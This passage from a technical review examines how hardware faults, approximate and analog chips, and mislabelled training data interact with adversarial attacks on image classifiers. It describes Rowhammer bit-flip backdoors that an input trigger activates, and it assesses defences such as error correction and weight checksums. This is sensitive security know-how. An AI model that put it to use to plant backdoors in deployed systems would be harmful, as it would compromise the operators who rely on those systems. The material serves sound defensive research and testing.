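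This could happen, and Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* that it does. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures in ten categories, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. They used TRADES, a method of adversarial training that pushes a network to give an altered picture the same answer as the original.

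In most of their comparisons, however, they injected no faults. They measured the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training pictures minus accuracy on new ones, because earlier research had linked a small gap to high fault tolerance. They compared TRADES with ordinary training and with Tikhonov regularisation, a penalty that discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

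| Data and network | Ordinary training | Tikhonov | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 9.26 | 6.95 | 17.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 8.01 | 4.90 | 8.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 8.60 | 3.29 | 8.83 |

Only CIFAR-10 shows a large difference between adversarial and ordinary training, and the size of that difference depends on the strength of the attacks used in training. The gap was 17.22 when attacks could change each pixel by 8/255 of its range, 10.97 at 4/255, and 8.19 at 2/255. The gap at 2/255 is smaller than the gap after ordinary training, so by this measure mild adversarial training made the network more tolerant of faults.

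The generalisation gap is a poor substitute for injecting faults. It measures how well an unchanged network handles new pictures, while fault tolerance is how well the network still handles the same pictures after a fault has altered it. A useless network that gives the same answer to every picture has almost no gap and tolerates nearly any fault.

Duddu and colleagues also compared how widely the weights varied, reasoning that a network with very unequal weights depends on a few important neurons, much like the two-weight classifier above. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.125 after TRADES and 0.032 after Tikhonov regularisation. In many networks, however, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten greatly changes the standard deviation without changing any answer or the effect of setting any weight to zero, so the network's tolerance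 of weights stuck at zero stays the same.

The researchers injected faults in one test, raising the share of parameters stuck at zero from 50% to 90%. Accuracy dropped by 26.93% in the adversarially trained network and by 1.14% in the Tikhonov-regularised one. This is direct evidence, but for a narrower claim. The comparison doesn't include a network with ordinary training, which might have done just as badly as the adversarially trained one. It also omits the accuracy lost before the share of faults reached 50%, so the regularised network's drop could be small because it had already lost most of its accuracy. Neither network was attacked during the test, so the results provide no information about I.

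Tsai and colleagues provide better evidence that the two kinds of robustness can conflict. They trained a small network with four fully connected layers on MNIST digits, using ordinary training, adversarial training and several methods that also allow for weight changes. They then attacked inputs and weights together in 100 steps. Each step moved every pixel by 0.01 and every weight by 0.0005 in whichever direction increased the network's error, within limits the researchers varied.

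The adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than the ordinary one. Training against weight changes only slightly improved resistance to altered inputs. Adversarial training with an added penalty on sensitivity to weight changes gave the best results. It raised the area under the accuracy curve, which summarizes accuracy across all the attack strengths, by about 24% compared with adversarial training alone.

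Unlike most of Duddu and colleagues' comparisons, this one changed the weights and included an ordinary network. But the weight changes were deliberate rather than accidental. No weight could move by more than 0.05 in 100 steps, and all of them moved in the most damaging direction. If a neuron receives 100 equal signals, 100 coordinated weight changes shift its sum about ten times as far as random changes of the same size typically would, because random changes mostly cancel out. A real fault usually makes a large change to a few weights, in a direction that doesn't depend on the damage it causes. A network could be sensitive to one kind of change and not the other. The researchers also published their accuracies as contour plots instead of numbers, so readers can't calculate I precisely.

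The claim that adversarial training lowers tolerance of accidental faults is therefore plausible but not established. Dangarikar and Merkel's results can't settle it because they trained all their networks adversarially. A direct test would inject the same random faults into ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a network and measure the accuracy of both on clean and attacked pictures.

### Approximate chips

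Some chips are designed to give slightly wrong results. An approximate multiplier, for example, saves energy by leaving out part of the circuit that an exact multiplier needs. It gets some products wrong, and makes the same mistake each time it multiplies the same two numbers. These errors are not hardware faults, because the chip is working as intended, but they show how wrong arithmetic affects a model under attack.

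Imprecise arithmetic could help defend a network against adversarial inputs. An attacker usually looks for the smallest alteration that pushes a picture over the boundary between two answers. If the chip's arithmetic moves that boundary slightly, an alteration tuned to the boundary under exact arithmetic may fall short. *Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi and colleagues, 2021) proposed this defence. According to *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?* (Siddique and Hoque, 2021), the design used a multiplier built from approximate adders, and the evidence came from attacks of a fixed strength.

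The weak point of such a defence is that the attacker may adapt. Suppose the four-input classifier subtracts 0.35 instead of 0.7, so that its score is 0.85, and a fault then flips its first weight from 1 to −1, which reduces the score to 0.25. An attacker who prepared on a fault-free copy lowers all four inputs by 0.1. This lowers the score by only 0.2 instead of 0.4, because lowering the first input now raises the score, which stays positive at 0.05. The fault halves the effect of the attack only because the attacker does not know about it. An attacker who does know raises the first input and lowers the other three, which lowers the score by the full 0.4, to −0.15, and produces the wrong answer.

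Siddique and Hoque tested eight approximate multipliers in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits. They used ten kinds of attack to alter images against the network with the exact multiplier, then ran the same images on every version. Their results under projected gradient descent, the many-step attack that Dangarikar and Merkel also used, provide all four cells. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the exact multiplier and two approximate ones, L40 and JV3. I is in percentage points and is calculated with the approximate multiplier in place of the hardware fault.

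| Largest change to a pixel | Exact | L40 | I for L40 | JV3 | I for JV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 90 | – | 93 | – |
| 0.05 | 97 | 85 | 4 | 70 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 93 | 72 | 13 | 74 | 14 |
| 0.15 | 80 | 45 | 27 | 73 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 59 | 24 | 27 | 32 | 22 |

All eight interactions are positive, and accuracy was also below the multiplicative baseline in every case. The size of the interaction is erratic, however. For JV3 it falls from 22 points to 2 and returns to 22 as the attack gets stronger, so a test at one strength could have shown a large interaction or almost none. More precise multipliers behaved much like the exact one. 1AGV lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 2 points, and under the strongest attack in the table the network using it had 59% accuracy, the same as the exact network.

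The most widely quoted result is a 53% loss of accuracy in an approximate network from an attack that reduced the exact network's accuracy by 0.06%. The attack only reduces the picture's contrast. The multiplier was JV3 according to the published table but L40 according to the text. The 53 points are the difference between the exact network's 98% accuracy before the attack and the approximate network's 45% under it. JV3 had already reduced accuracy to 93%, so the attack itself accounts for 48 points. That is still a very large interaction, and it doesn't need an attacker, because poor light can reduce contrast too. Random noise had a similar effect. With noise of up to 0.5 per pixel, the exact network was 95% accurate and the JV3 network 77%, an interaction of 13 points. JV3 seems to have made the network fragile in general, not only under carefully calculated attacks.

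Siddique and Hoque also found cases that support the idea of a defence. With another multiplier, L1G, two approximate networks were more accurate than their exact counterparts under projected gradient descent. But when the researchers reduced the contrast instead, one of these approximate networks lost more than 75% of its accuracy. L1G could therefore appear to help or harm, depending on the attack. In AlexNet, a larger network tested on CIFAR-10, the approximate multipliers made little difference.

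None of these attacks took the approximate arithmetic into account, so the evidence that it weakens a network is stronger than the evidence that it protects one. When an approximate network did better than the exact one, the reason may have been that the attacker had prepared for a different network. When it did worse, an attack adapted to it should do at least as much damage. The same caution applies to the researchers' finding that quantisation, the rounding of numbers to 8 bits, raised the exact network's accuracy under attack by 58 points, because they generated the attacks before rounding the numbers.

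### Permanent faults in approximate chips

An approximate chip can also develop a real fault. Siddique, Basu and Hoque (2021), in *Exploring Fault-Energy Trade-offs in Approximate DNN Hardware Accelerators*, simulated a multiplier with one output bit stuck at 0 or 1. The chips they modelled reuse each multiplier for many calculations, so one stuck bit can corrupt many results. They report that a permanent fault reduced accuracy by up to 66% in an approximate chip, while the same fault reduced it by only 9% in an exact one. The simulations did not include an attack, so these figures cover only imprecision combined with a fault.

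The comparison exaggerates the effect of the fault, because both losses are measured against the exact, fault-free network. The 66% therefore includes any accuracy lost to the approximate multiplier alone. The study's results for a fully connected network on MNIST digits, with a bit stuck at 0 in its first layer, allow a fair comparison. KTY and KX2 are approximate multipliers. Some of the accuracies are calculated from the published losses.

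| Multiplier and stuck bit | Exact, no fault | Exact, fault | Approximate, no fault | Approximate, fault | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTY, tenth bit | 94.81 | 86.54 | 68.19 | 16.30 | 43.6 |
| KTY, seventh bit | 94.81 | 94.19 | 68.19 | 60.32 | 7.3 |
| KX2, tenth bit | 94.81 | 86.54 | 94.53 | 85.69 | 0.6 |

With the tenth bit stuck, the KTY network ends up 78.5 points below the exact, fault-free network. The imprecision accounts for 26.6 of these points, the fault for 8.3 and the interaction for 43.6, so amplification makes up more than half of the loss. KX2 shows almost no amplification with the same fault. Margins probably explain this difference too. Even without the fault, KTY makes the network wrong on more than a quarter of the pictures it used to get right, and presumably narrows the margins on many others, while KX2 hardly affects it. Siddique and colleagues give single accuracies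 without a spread across retrained networks, so the small interaction for KX2 may be chance, but 43.6 points is hard to explain that way.

### Analog chips and random noise

Analog in-memory chips are imprecise in a different way. They store each weight as the electrical conductance of memory cells and use electric currents to multiply and add, which saves the energy of moving weights to a processor. Some noise arises once, when the chip's operator writes the weights and slightly misses the intended values, and the rest changes with every calculation.

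Earlier simulations, including those in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020), suggested that analog in-memory computing hardware resists adversarial attacks. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Lammie, Büchel and colleagues write that the attacker in those simulations did not know how the hardware worked, and that nobody had tested the claim on a real chip. They tested it at IBM on a phase-change memory chip, using a CIFAR-10 image classifier. They used projected gradient descent and two attacks that don't require the network's weights, one of which changes a single pixel.

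The attacks succeeded least often on the analog chip. They succeeded more often on a digital chip with rounded numbers, more often still on the same network in full precision, and most often on the original network, which had not been trained with simulated hardware noise. For this comparison, the researchers used a software model of the analog chip to prepare the attacks on it, but attacked every other version directly.

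They then gave the attacker full access to the analog chip. The attacker ran each picture on the chip, recorded the signals in every layer, inferred the chip's actual weights from them, and used those weights to calculate the next alteration. These attacks were more effective than the ones prepared on the software model, so part of the apparent protection had come from the attacker's incomplete knowledge, but they were still less effective than attacks on the digital chip. This is the best evidence so far that imprecise hardware can weaken an attack designed for it.

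Two doubts remain about this protection. First, an attacker can run the same picture many times and average the results to find the direction of attack that random noise obscures in a single run. The protection has therefore been tested only up to the strongest such attack anyone has tried. Second, it is unclear why the noise protects. In simulations, Lammie and colleagues found that noise fixed once, when the weights are written, protected as well as noise that changes with each calculation. If noise protected because attackers cannot predict it, changing noise should work better, since an attacker who can probe the chip can learn fixed errors. Instead, protection depended on the amount of noise and whether its effect varied with the input. For the same loss of ordinary accuracy, input-independent noise added to a layer's output protected better than noise in the weights, whose effect varies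 with the input.

Their way of counting successes also slightly favours noisy hardware, because they consider only pictures that the chip classifies correctly before the attack. Noise lowered accuracy without an attack by about 4 percentage points, to 84.31%. The pictures misclassified because of noise probably had narrow margins and would have been easy to attack, so leaving them out makes the attack look less successful. With so few pictures excluded, this can account for a difference of at most about 5 percentage points. In terms of the four cells, their success rate is roughly 1 − A11/A10 on the noisy chip and 1 − A01/A00 on a precise one. A lower rate on the noisy chip therefore means that accuracy under noise and attack together exceeds the multiplicative baseline. It doesn't necessarily mean that the noisy chip classifies more pictures correctly under attack, which an operator would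 need to check separately.

More recent work supports this. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that training a network to tolerate the imperfections of analog memory cells also made it significantly more robust to attacks, even when the training only partly anticipated those imperfections. Tsai and colleagues, by contrast, found that training against weight changes did little to protect against altered inputs. The two studies changed the weights in different ways, which may explain the disagreement. Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlikely Hero*, also present the imperfections of chips that calculate with light as a built-in defence.

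Lammie and colleagues, however, cite several proposed attacks that exploit the irregularities of resistive memory, another analog technology, though these too had been tested only in simulation. Noise in a working chip spreads small errors over all the weights, while a stuck cell makes one large error that stays in place, so evidence that noise protects a network gives no reason to expect that a fault will.

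### What decides the sign, and what to cross

The results above conflict less than they seem to, because they come from setups that differ in how much margin the hardware leaves and what the attacker knows. KX2 and 1AGV left the margins nearly intact and hardly interacted with a fault or an attack. KTY, L40 and JV3 reduced accuracy more and amplified the effect of the subsequent fault or attack. On the analog chip, noise reduced accuracy but also made attacks less effective, so lost margin alone doesn't determine the sign of the interaction. The sign also depends on whether the arithmetic errors strengthen or weaken the attacker's influence on the score.

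A realistic attacker usually doesn't know about an accidental fault. Someone who prepares altered pictures on a fault-free copy of a road-sign classifier can't know that one car's computer has a stuck bit. However, an attacker who can query that car adapts to the fault without knowing it exists. If the manufacturer built imprecision into every chip, a tester should assume that the attacker has bought one of those chips.

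A tester therefore needs more than one kind of altered picture. Four conditions, each measured on sound and faulty hardware, separate the main explanations:

| Pictures | What a comparison of sound and faulty hardware shows |
|---|---|
| Clean | The harm of the fault alone |
| Random noise as large as the attack | Whether the fault makes the network fragile in general |
| Attack prepared on sound hardware | The risk from an attacker who doesn't know about the fault |
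| Attack prepared on the faulty hardware | Whether any protection survives once the attacker adapts |

If the fault weakens an attack prepared on sound hardware but not one adapted to the faulty hardware, it protects the network only because the first attack did not account for it. If random input noise interacts with the fault as strongly as the attack does, the remedy is probably more margin rather than a better defence against attackers. When the hardware itself is randomly noisy, the adapted attack has to average over repeated runs, and the tester should increase the number of runs until the attack stops improving.

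The test should include faults that enlarge weights or reverse their signs. Weights stuck at zero are easy to simulate, but they always reduce the attacker's influence through the affected input, so a test that uses only these faults is biased towards finding that the fault and the attack cancel out. Testing both an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of the network under the same conditions would also supply the comparison missing from the debate over adversarial training.

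Tests also need to vary the strength of the attack. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, treat adversarial inputs as a kind of fault and recommend measuring how performance declines as they get stronger, rather than testing at one fixed limit. JV3's erratic interactions show why this is worth doing.

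## Deliberate memory faults that an input later triggers

An attacker who can deliberately cause memory faults can choose which weight to corrupt, then alter an image to exploit that corruption. This creates a backdoor without planting any training data. The network behaves normally until a bit in its memory has been flipped and it receives an input containing the right trigger. This combination is the clearest case of two faults amplifying each other.

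Attackers usually cause the fault with Rowhammer, which flips bits in a row of memory by repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows. The attacker's program does not need write access to the rows it damages, so it can corrupt data that belongs to another user of the same machine.

### How the flip and the trigger multiply

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mechanism with one neuron near the end of a network. On an ordinary picture, the neuron outputs 0.1. The network multiplies this by a weight of 0.75 and adds the result to the score for the answer the attacker wants. One flipped bit doubles the weight. The trigger, a faint pattern added to the picture, raises the neuron's output to 10.

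| Condition | Signal × weight | Contribution to the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No flip, no trigger | 0.1 × 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Flip alone | 0.1 × 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Trigger alone | 10 × 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Both | 10 × 1.5 | 15 |

The flip alone adds less than 0.1 to the score, so ordinary pictures nearly always keep their labels. The trigger alone adds much more, but it also raises the scores for all the other answers, because the same neuron feeds them. With the flip, the attacker's answer gains the most. In the notation of the previous section, the product Δ·δ is 0.75 × 9.9, or about 7.4, which is half of the final contribution. In the four-input classifier, the product was only 0.1 and worked against the attacker.

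To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues measured the percentage of test images that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Because this percentage measures harm directly, I is the percentage with both the flip and the trigger, minus the percentages with each alone, plus the percentage with neither. GTSRB is a set of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Pictures | Neither (inferred) | Flip alone | Trigger alone | Both | I |
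|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 10.24 | 14.26 | 99.96 | 85.5 |
| GTSRB | 2.3 | 3.27 | 4.57 | 99.35 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 99.93 | 98.3 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 99.33 | 98.7 |

The researchers did not publish the "neither" column, but its values can be estimated from the number of classes. A network gives each CIFAR-10 picture one of ten answers, so the average share per answer is 10%. Even if the missing value were zero, the interaction for CIFAR-10 would be 75 points. Results with both faults present varied by less than one point between trials, so chance can't explain interactions of this size.

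These figures show that the trigger rarely produces the attacker's answer on the intact network, but it may still cause other errors there. If the trigger sent every picture to some other wrong class, the attacker's class would still receive about 10% on average across the possible targets, close to the 14.26% observed. The published figures therefore leave the interaction in ordinary accuracy uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the flip reduced accuracy on clean pictures by only 0.01 points from 87.45%. With both faults, accuracy must be about 10%, because the network is right only on pictures that truly belong to the attacker's class. I is then roughly A01 − 10, where A01 is the intact network's accuracy on pictures with the trigger. It could be anywhere from near zero, if the trigger alone reduces accuracy to about 10%, to 77 points, if the trigger alone has no effect.

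The trigger also poorly represents what an attacker could do without a memory fault, because the researchers designed it for the altered network. They also tried a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to push any picture towards a chosen class on the intact network. It succeeded on 44% of pictures from CIFAR-10, 29% from GTSRB, 34% from CIFAR-100 and 56% from ImageNet. The flip and its trigger had success rates 43 to 71 percentage points higher. This difference is a better measure of how much the memory fault helps an attacker, although the comparison does not establish that the two patterns were equally visible.

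### From visible damage to hidden backdoors

The first research on single bit flips studied damage that anyone would notice. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested 19 image classifiers. They flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, in eight small networks for MNIST digits, and tested a sample in larger networks. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. Between 40% and 50% of the parameters were vulnerable in most networks, and the worst flips reduced accuracy by over 90%.

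If only one of the 32 bits in each vulnerable parameter is dangerous, a random flip does this much harm about 1.5% of the time. An attacker who can't choose which bits to flip may therefore succeed by causing many flips. Hong and colleagues found that such "blind" attacks could work in a simulated cloud service where attacker and victim shared a machine.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, later caused this kind of damage by flipping real bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics card for workstations and servers. They attacked five ImageNet classifiers that stored their weights in 16 bits. In the worst of 50 attempts on each, a single flip reduced average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%. Another flip was just as destructive, but two others hit less important bits and changed the average by at most 0.02 points. This attack needs no trigger, and an ordinary accuracy test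 would reveal it.

A backdoor has to leave accuracy intact. *TBT* (2019) claims to be the first attack to insert one by flipping bits after deployment. According to Li and colleagues, TBT and two of its successors each needed around a hundred flips, while two others needed around ten. All five attacked quantised networks. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol, Islam and colleagues objected that simulations of such attacks often ignored the limits of real memory. They optimised the weight changes and the trigger together within those limits, and claimed the first complete backdoor attack of this kind on real hardware.

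The 2025 attack by Li and colleagues needs only one bit flip in a full-precision network. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports nearly the same result for quantised networks, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy. The attacker selected these flips because they worked well, so the figures don't show what a random flip would do.

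An attacker might train and release a network that behaves normally until the attacker flips about one bit on the victim's machine, as *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) describes. Li and colleagues point out that this attack makes the network misclassify one particular picture and has no trigger that works on others.

*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) injects the faults during fine-tuning, the further training of a network that has already learned a general task. The faults make the processor skip instructions while it handles some pictures of one class, so the network learns to associate the resulting internal state with that class. After deployment, the network gives the same label to a slightly altered picture that reproduces this state. The hardware works correctly by then, and only the trained weights preserve the effect of the fault. The paper cites an earlier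 laser experiment as evidence that such instruction skips are practical.

They also define a useful control called successful validation, in which the altered picture must fool the infected network while the uninfected one still gives its original answer. However, an attack can count towards their headline success rate without passing this control.

| Study | Networks | Fault | Ordinary accuracy | Trigger success | Access assumed |
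|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 19 image classifiers | 1 flip | Worst flips destroy over 90% of it | No trigger | Same machine; knowledge of the network optional |
| *GPUHammer* | 5 ImageNet classifiers | 1 flip | Falls to 0.08% on average | No trigger | Same graphics card, error correction off |
| *DeepBaR* | VGG-19, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | Skipped instructions in training | Falls by up to 0.8% on average | 98.30%, 97.94%, 88.94% | Faults during training; weights and code |
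| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18, VGG-16, PreAct-ResNet-18, ViT-B-16 | 1 flip | Falls by 0.003 to 0.16 points | 99.3% to 99.96% | Same machine; weights and some clean pictures |
| Li et al. | Quantised networks, including a vision transformer | 1 flip | No loss on average | 98.9% on average | Vulnerable memory; knowledge of the weights |

### What an attacker needs

On their project website, Li and colleagues list four conditions for the attack. The computer's memory must be vulnerable, and the attacker must run a program on the same physical computer as the network, know the network's structure and weights, and be able to submit pictures with the trigger. According to the website, billions of devices have vulnerable memory cells. In the paper, however, the researchers judge the practical risk to be low, because many companies keep their models secret and sharing a machine with the target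 may be difficult.

Keeping a network's details secret gives only partial protection. Anyone can download an openly published model, and *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, studies attackers who have incomplete knowledge of the network.

Retraining is a stronger obstacle. After Li and colleagues trained their networks for five more passes through the data, an attacker who adapted to the change succeeded on average 13% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 5% or less on the other datasets. The CIFAR-10 rate is close to what the trigger achieved without any flip, so most flips no longer helped. The best combinations still succeeded about 99% of the time, but an attacker who does not know the new weights would have to find one by trial and error, with more chances for someone to notice.

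The physical evidence is narrower than a reader might infer from the success rates. Li and colleagues found 22,918 cells that they could flip in the DDR3 and DDR4 memory of two computers, and confirmed that the same cells remained vulnerable after a restart. Their success rates are averages over many candidate weights and do not separate flips in real memory from changes made in software. A wrong weight has the same effect on the arithmetic either way, so the physical experiment matters because it shows that an attacker can flip a bit in the right place. The supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* also reports 22,918 vulnerable cells on two machines, so the two papers apparently rely on one survey of the same memory and are not independent evidence about hardware.

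Weak cells differ from one computer to another, and *ROBBIN* (2026) stresses that this variation makes it hard to guarantee the flips a backdoor requires on any given device. *BridgeHammer* (2026) instead fits the backdoor to the bits that flip on one particular machine, where the processor and an integrated graphics chip share memory. It argues that earlier attacks, which chose the ideal bits first, could cause unwanted extra flips. A backdoor fitted to one machine may not work on another of the same model, so a manufacturer who tests one unit learns little about the rest.

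### What error correction and integrity checks stop

Error-correcting memory should defeat a backdoor that depends on one flipped bit, because it repairs single flips. Lin and colleagues recommended it as a defense against their *GPUHammer* attack, which they tested with error correction off. Error correction takes up about 6.5% of the A6000's memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. They found no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, but caution that different access patterns might produce some. The A100's memory also has built-in error correction that could hide single flips.

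More intense attacks have since weakened this defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with error correction off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the earlier work. On these cards, the error-correcting code corrects one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detects two, but three can pass unnoticed or lead to a false correction. Among roughly 190,000 flipped bits, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flips and only two blocks with three, both on the same card, so error correction would have repaired nearly all of the damage.

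With error correction on, the A6000 still crashed about once an hour from double errors, and the researchers also gained administrator control of the machine. They exploited triple errors and a delay of about 10 milliseconds between the card detecting a double error and shutting down, during which programs could still use the corrupted data. *GPUBreach* (2026) had already used flips in graphics memory to gain such control. Neither attack inserts a backdoor into a network. To insert one on error-correcting memory, an attacker would need three flips in the right block, which holds only four full-precision weights, and would probably damage neighbouring weights too. But an attacker with control of the whole machine could presumably rewrite the weights directly, so the backdoor would no longer depend on a precise memory fault.

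A weight-integrity check is a second line of defence. Software calculates a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and compares it with a trusted value. Any single flip should change the checksum. The check must read the weights in working memory, because Rowhammer leaves the file on disk unchanged. Li and colleagues object that operators usually run such checks only at intervals, so an attacker can flip a bit between them. They also object that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth. They did not measure the effect of either problem. A flip that stays in memory can survive only until the next check, but even a short interval may be too long, because the attacker may need to succeed on only one picture. A camera that classifies 30 pictures a second could process 108,000 between hourly checks.

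The trusted checksum must also come from a network without a backdoor. If faults during training planted the backdoor, as in DeepBaR, a checksum calculated after training matches the infected weights, so checking it later won't reveal the problem. For this case, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues propose retraining the network on their altered images, which reduced the trigger's success rate to roughly 5%. The defender needs to have such images to do this.

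Checking only the weights misses faults in other parts of a network. Gongye and Fei, in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, changed one bit at a time in the saved files of quantised networks and ran the altered files on real processors. On a commercial accelerator, between a fifth and a quarter of the bits could, if flipped, cause a crash, a frozen system or a serious loss of accuracy. Some of these bits were in scaling factors, the numbers that convert between ordinary values and the small integers of a quantised network. Flipping one of them could make a network no better than guessing, although Hong and colleagues had found that quantisation made the weights much less vulnerable. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that a fault in a protective component can let a harmful input through.

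### Why both separate tests pass

Routine tests vary either the memory fault or the input, so they miss this backdoor, which requires one particular fault together with one particular input alteration. In the CIFAR-10 case, a hardware test would record a drop of 0.01 points, and the trigger would produce the attacker's answer in only 14% of cases on the intact network. Tools that look for backdoors before deployment examine the network before the bit has flipped. One of them, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for one that is unusually small. In the quantised networks of Li et al., it failed to identify the backdoor reliably even after the flip.

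Combining random flips with standard adversarial pictures would probably also miss the backdoor. The final layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 5,120 weights of 32 bits each, and Li and colleagues counted 789 weights with a bit their attack could use. A random flip in that layer would hit one of those bits about once in 208 attempts, and the test would still need the matching trigger. A test for deliberate faults has to search for the worst pair of flip and alteration, within limits on how many bits an attacker can change in the deployed memory and how visible the alteration may be. It should report accuracy and the share of attacker-chosen answers for the intact and flipped networks, each on pictures with and without the trigger. Li and colleagues' published results only partly cover the intact network on pictures with the trigger.

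No search can cover every possible pair, so the tester should also check the protections on the deployed machine, because an operator may have switched off error correction to gain speed. The tester can change a bit in a test copy of the network while it runs, then measure how long the integrity check takes to detect the change and how many answers the system gives in the meantime. The tester should repeat this trial on scaling factors and program code. NVIDIA cards count the errors they correct, and a sudden rise in that count would be worth investigating even if every correction succeeded.

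## Training-data errors that make adversarial attacks easier

Wrong labels make a network easier to attack when it memorises them during training, whereas a bit-flip backdoor needs a fault in the memory of a running machine. A large network can learn the label of every training picture, including the wrong labels, and so misclassify each mislabelled picture. A small change to a correctly classified picture close to one of these is then enough to make the network misclassify it too.

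A one-dimensional example shows why test accuracy can fail to reveal this. The inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the right answer is "low" below 50 and "high" above it. Of 1,000 training examples, 20 have the wrong label, at 2.5, 7.5 and so on up to 97.5. The model learns the rule, except that it gives the wrong answer within 0.01 of each mislabelled example. These wrong regions cover only 0.4% of the line, but an attacker who can move an input by up to 1 can reach one of them from 40.4% of the line. Another 2% of the line is within 1 of the boundary at 50, so the attacker could push those inputs across it even if every label were correct.

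| | Clean input | Attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| All training labels right | 100% | 98% |
| 2% of training labels wrong | 99.6% | 57.6% |

The interaction I is 99.6 + 98 − 100 − 57.6 = 40 percentage points. A team that checked only accuracy on clean inputs would see a loss of 0.4 points and might decide the labels were good enough.

A model interpolates its training data when it fits every label, and this overfitting is benign if the model still does well on new data. Overfitting is not always benign, even without an attacker. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet, a common type of image network, overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

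### A theorem on label noise

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) showed that if labels can be wrong anywhere, a model that fits all of them will misclassify some input in every region, however small, as the data grow without limit. That result does not give the amount of data needed. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) gave a finite amount in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, but assumed that much of the data lies in dense clusters and that each cluster contains a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) removed both assumptions in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*.

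Their theorem concerns adversarial risk, the probability that a new input x has some point within distance ρ at which the model f gives an answer that is wrong for x. Ordinary mistakes count too, because that point can be x itself. For two classes, the theorem states that if

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) × η)) × ln(2N / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits all m training labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C) / 4.

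| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of training examples | To be calculated |
| C | A region of possible inputs, which the user of the theorem chooses | All inputs |
| μ(C) | Share of inputs that fall in C | 1 |
| ρ | Largest change the attacker can make | Enters through N |
| N | Smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover C | 100 |
| η | Probability that a training label is wrong | 0.05 |
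| δ | Largest allowed probability that the guarantee fails | 0.01 |

With these values, m must be at least (800 / 0.05) × ln(20,000), or about 158,000. Roughly 7,900 of those labels would be wrong. With 99% probability, a model that fits them all would be open to attack on at least a quarter of its inputs.

The proof looks for a mislabelled example near many correct inputs:

1. One of the two classes accounts for at least half of the probability in C. With high probability, at least μ(C) × m / 4 training examples come from that part of C.
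2. N balls of radius ρ/2 cover this part. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of its probability. The discarded balls hold less than half in total, so the remaining ones hold more than half.
3. Each training example from this class has a probability of at least η/(2N) of landing in a given remaining ball with a wrong label. The required m makes it very likely that every remaining ball contains at least one such example.
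4. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart. The attacker can therefore move every input in these balls to a mislabelled example, where the model gives the wrong answer. These inputs make up at least half of a half of C, which gives μ(C) / 4.

The guarantee is conservative. If the 100 balls did not overlap, were equally likely and each contained a single class, about 18,400 examples would be enough to put a wrong label in every ball with 99% probability. Every input would then be vulnerable, rather than only a quarter.

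Multiplying both sides of the condition by η shows that the expected number of wrong labels, η × m, determines whether the guarantee applies. A team that doubles its dataset without improving the labels doubles this number. Test accuracy may well improve with the extra data, even as more inputs become close enough to a mislabelled example to be attacked. The argument applies only to models that still fit every label in the larger dataset.

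### Why the theorem does not explain real networks

The number of balls grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, and an MNIST picture has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. For an attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires at least 10⁷⁸⁴ training pictures if C contains every possible picture. This rough figure seems too high, since five balls per dimension are enough, which gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. No training set could be as large as either number, yet wrong labels visibly weaken networks trained on about 50,000 MNIST pictures.

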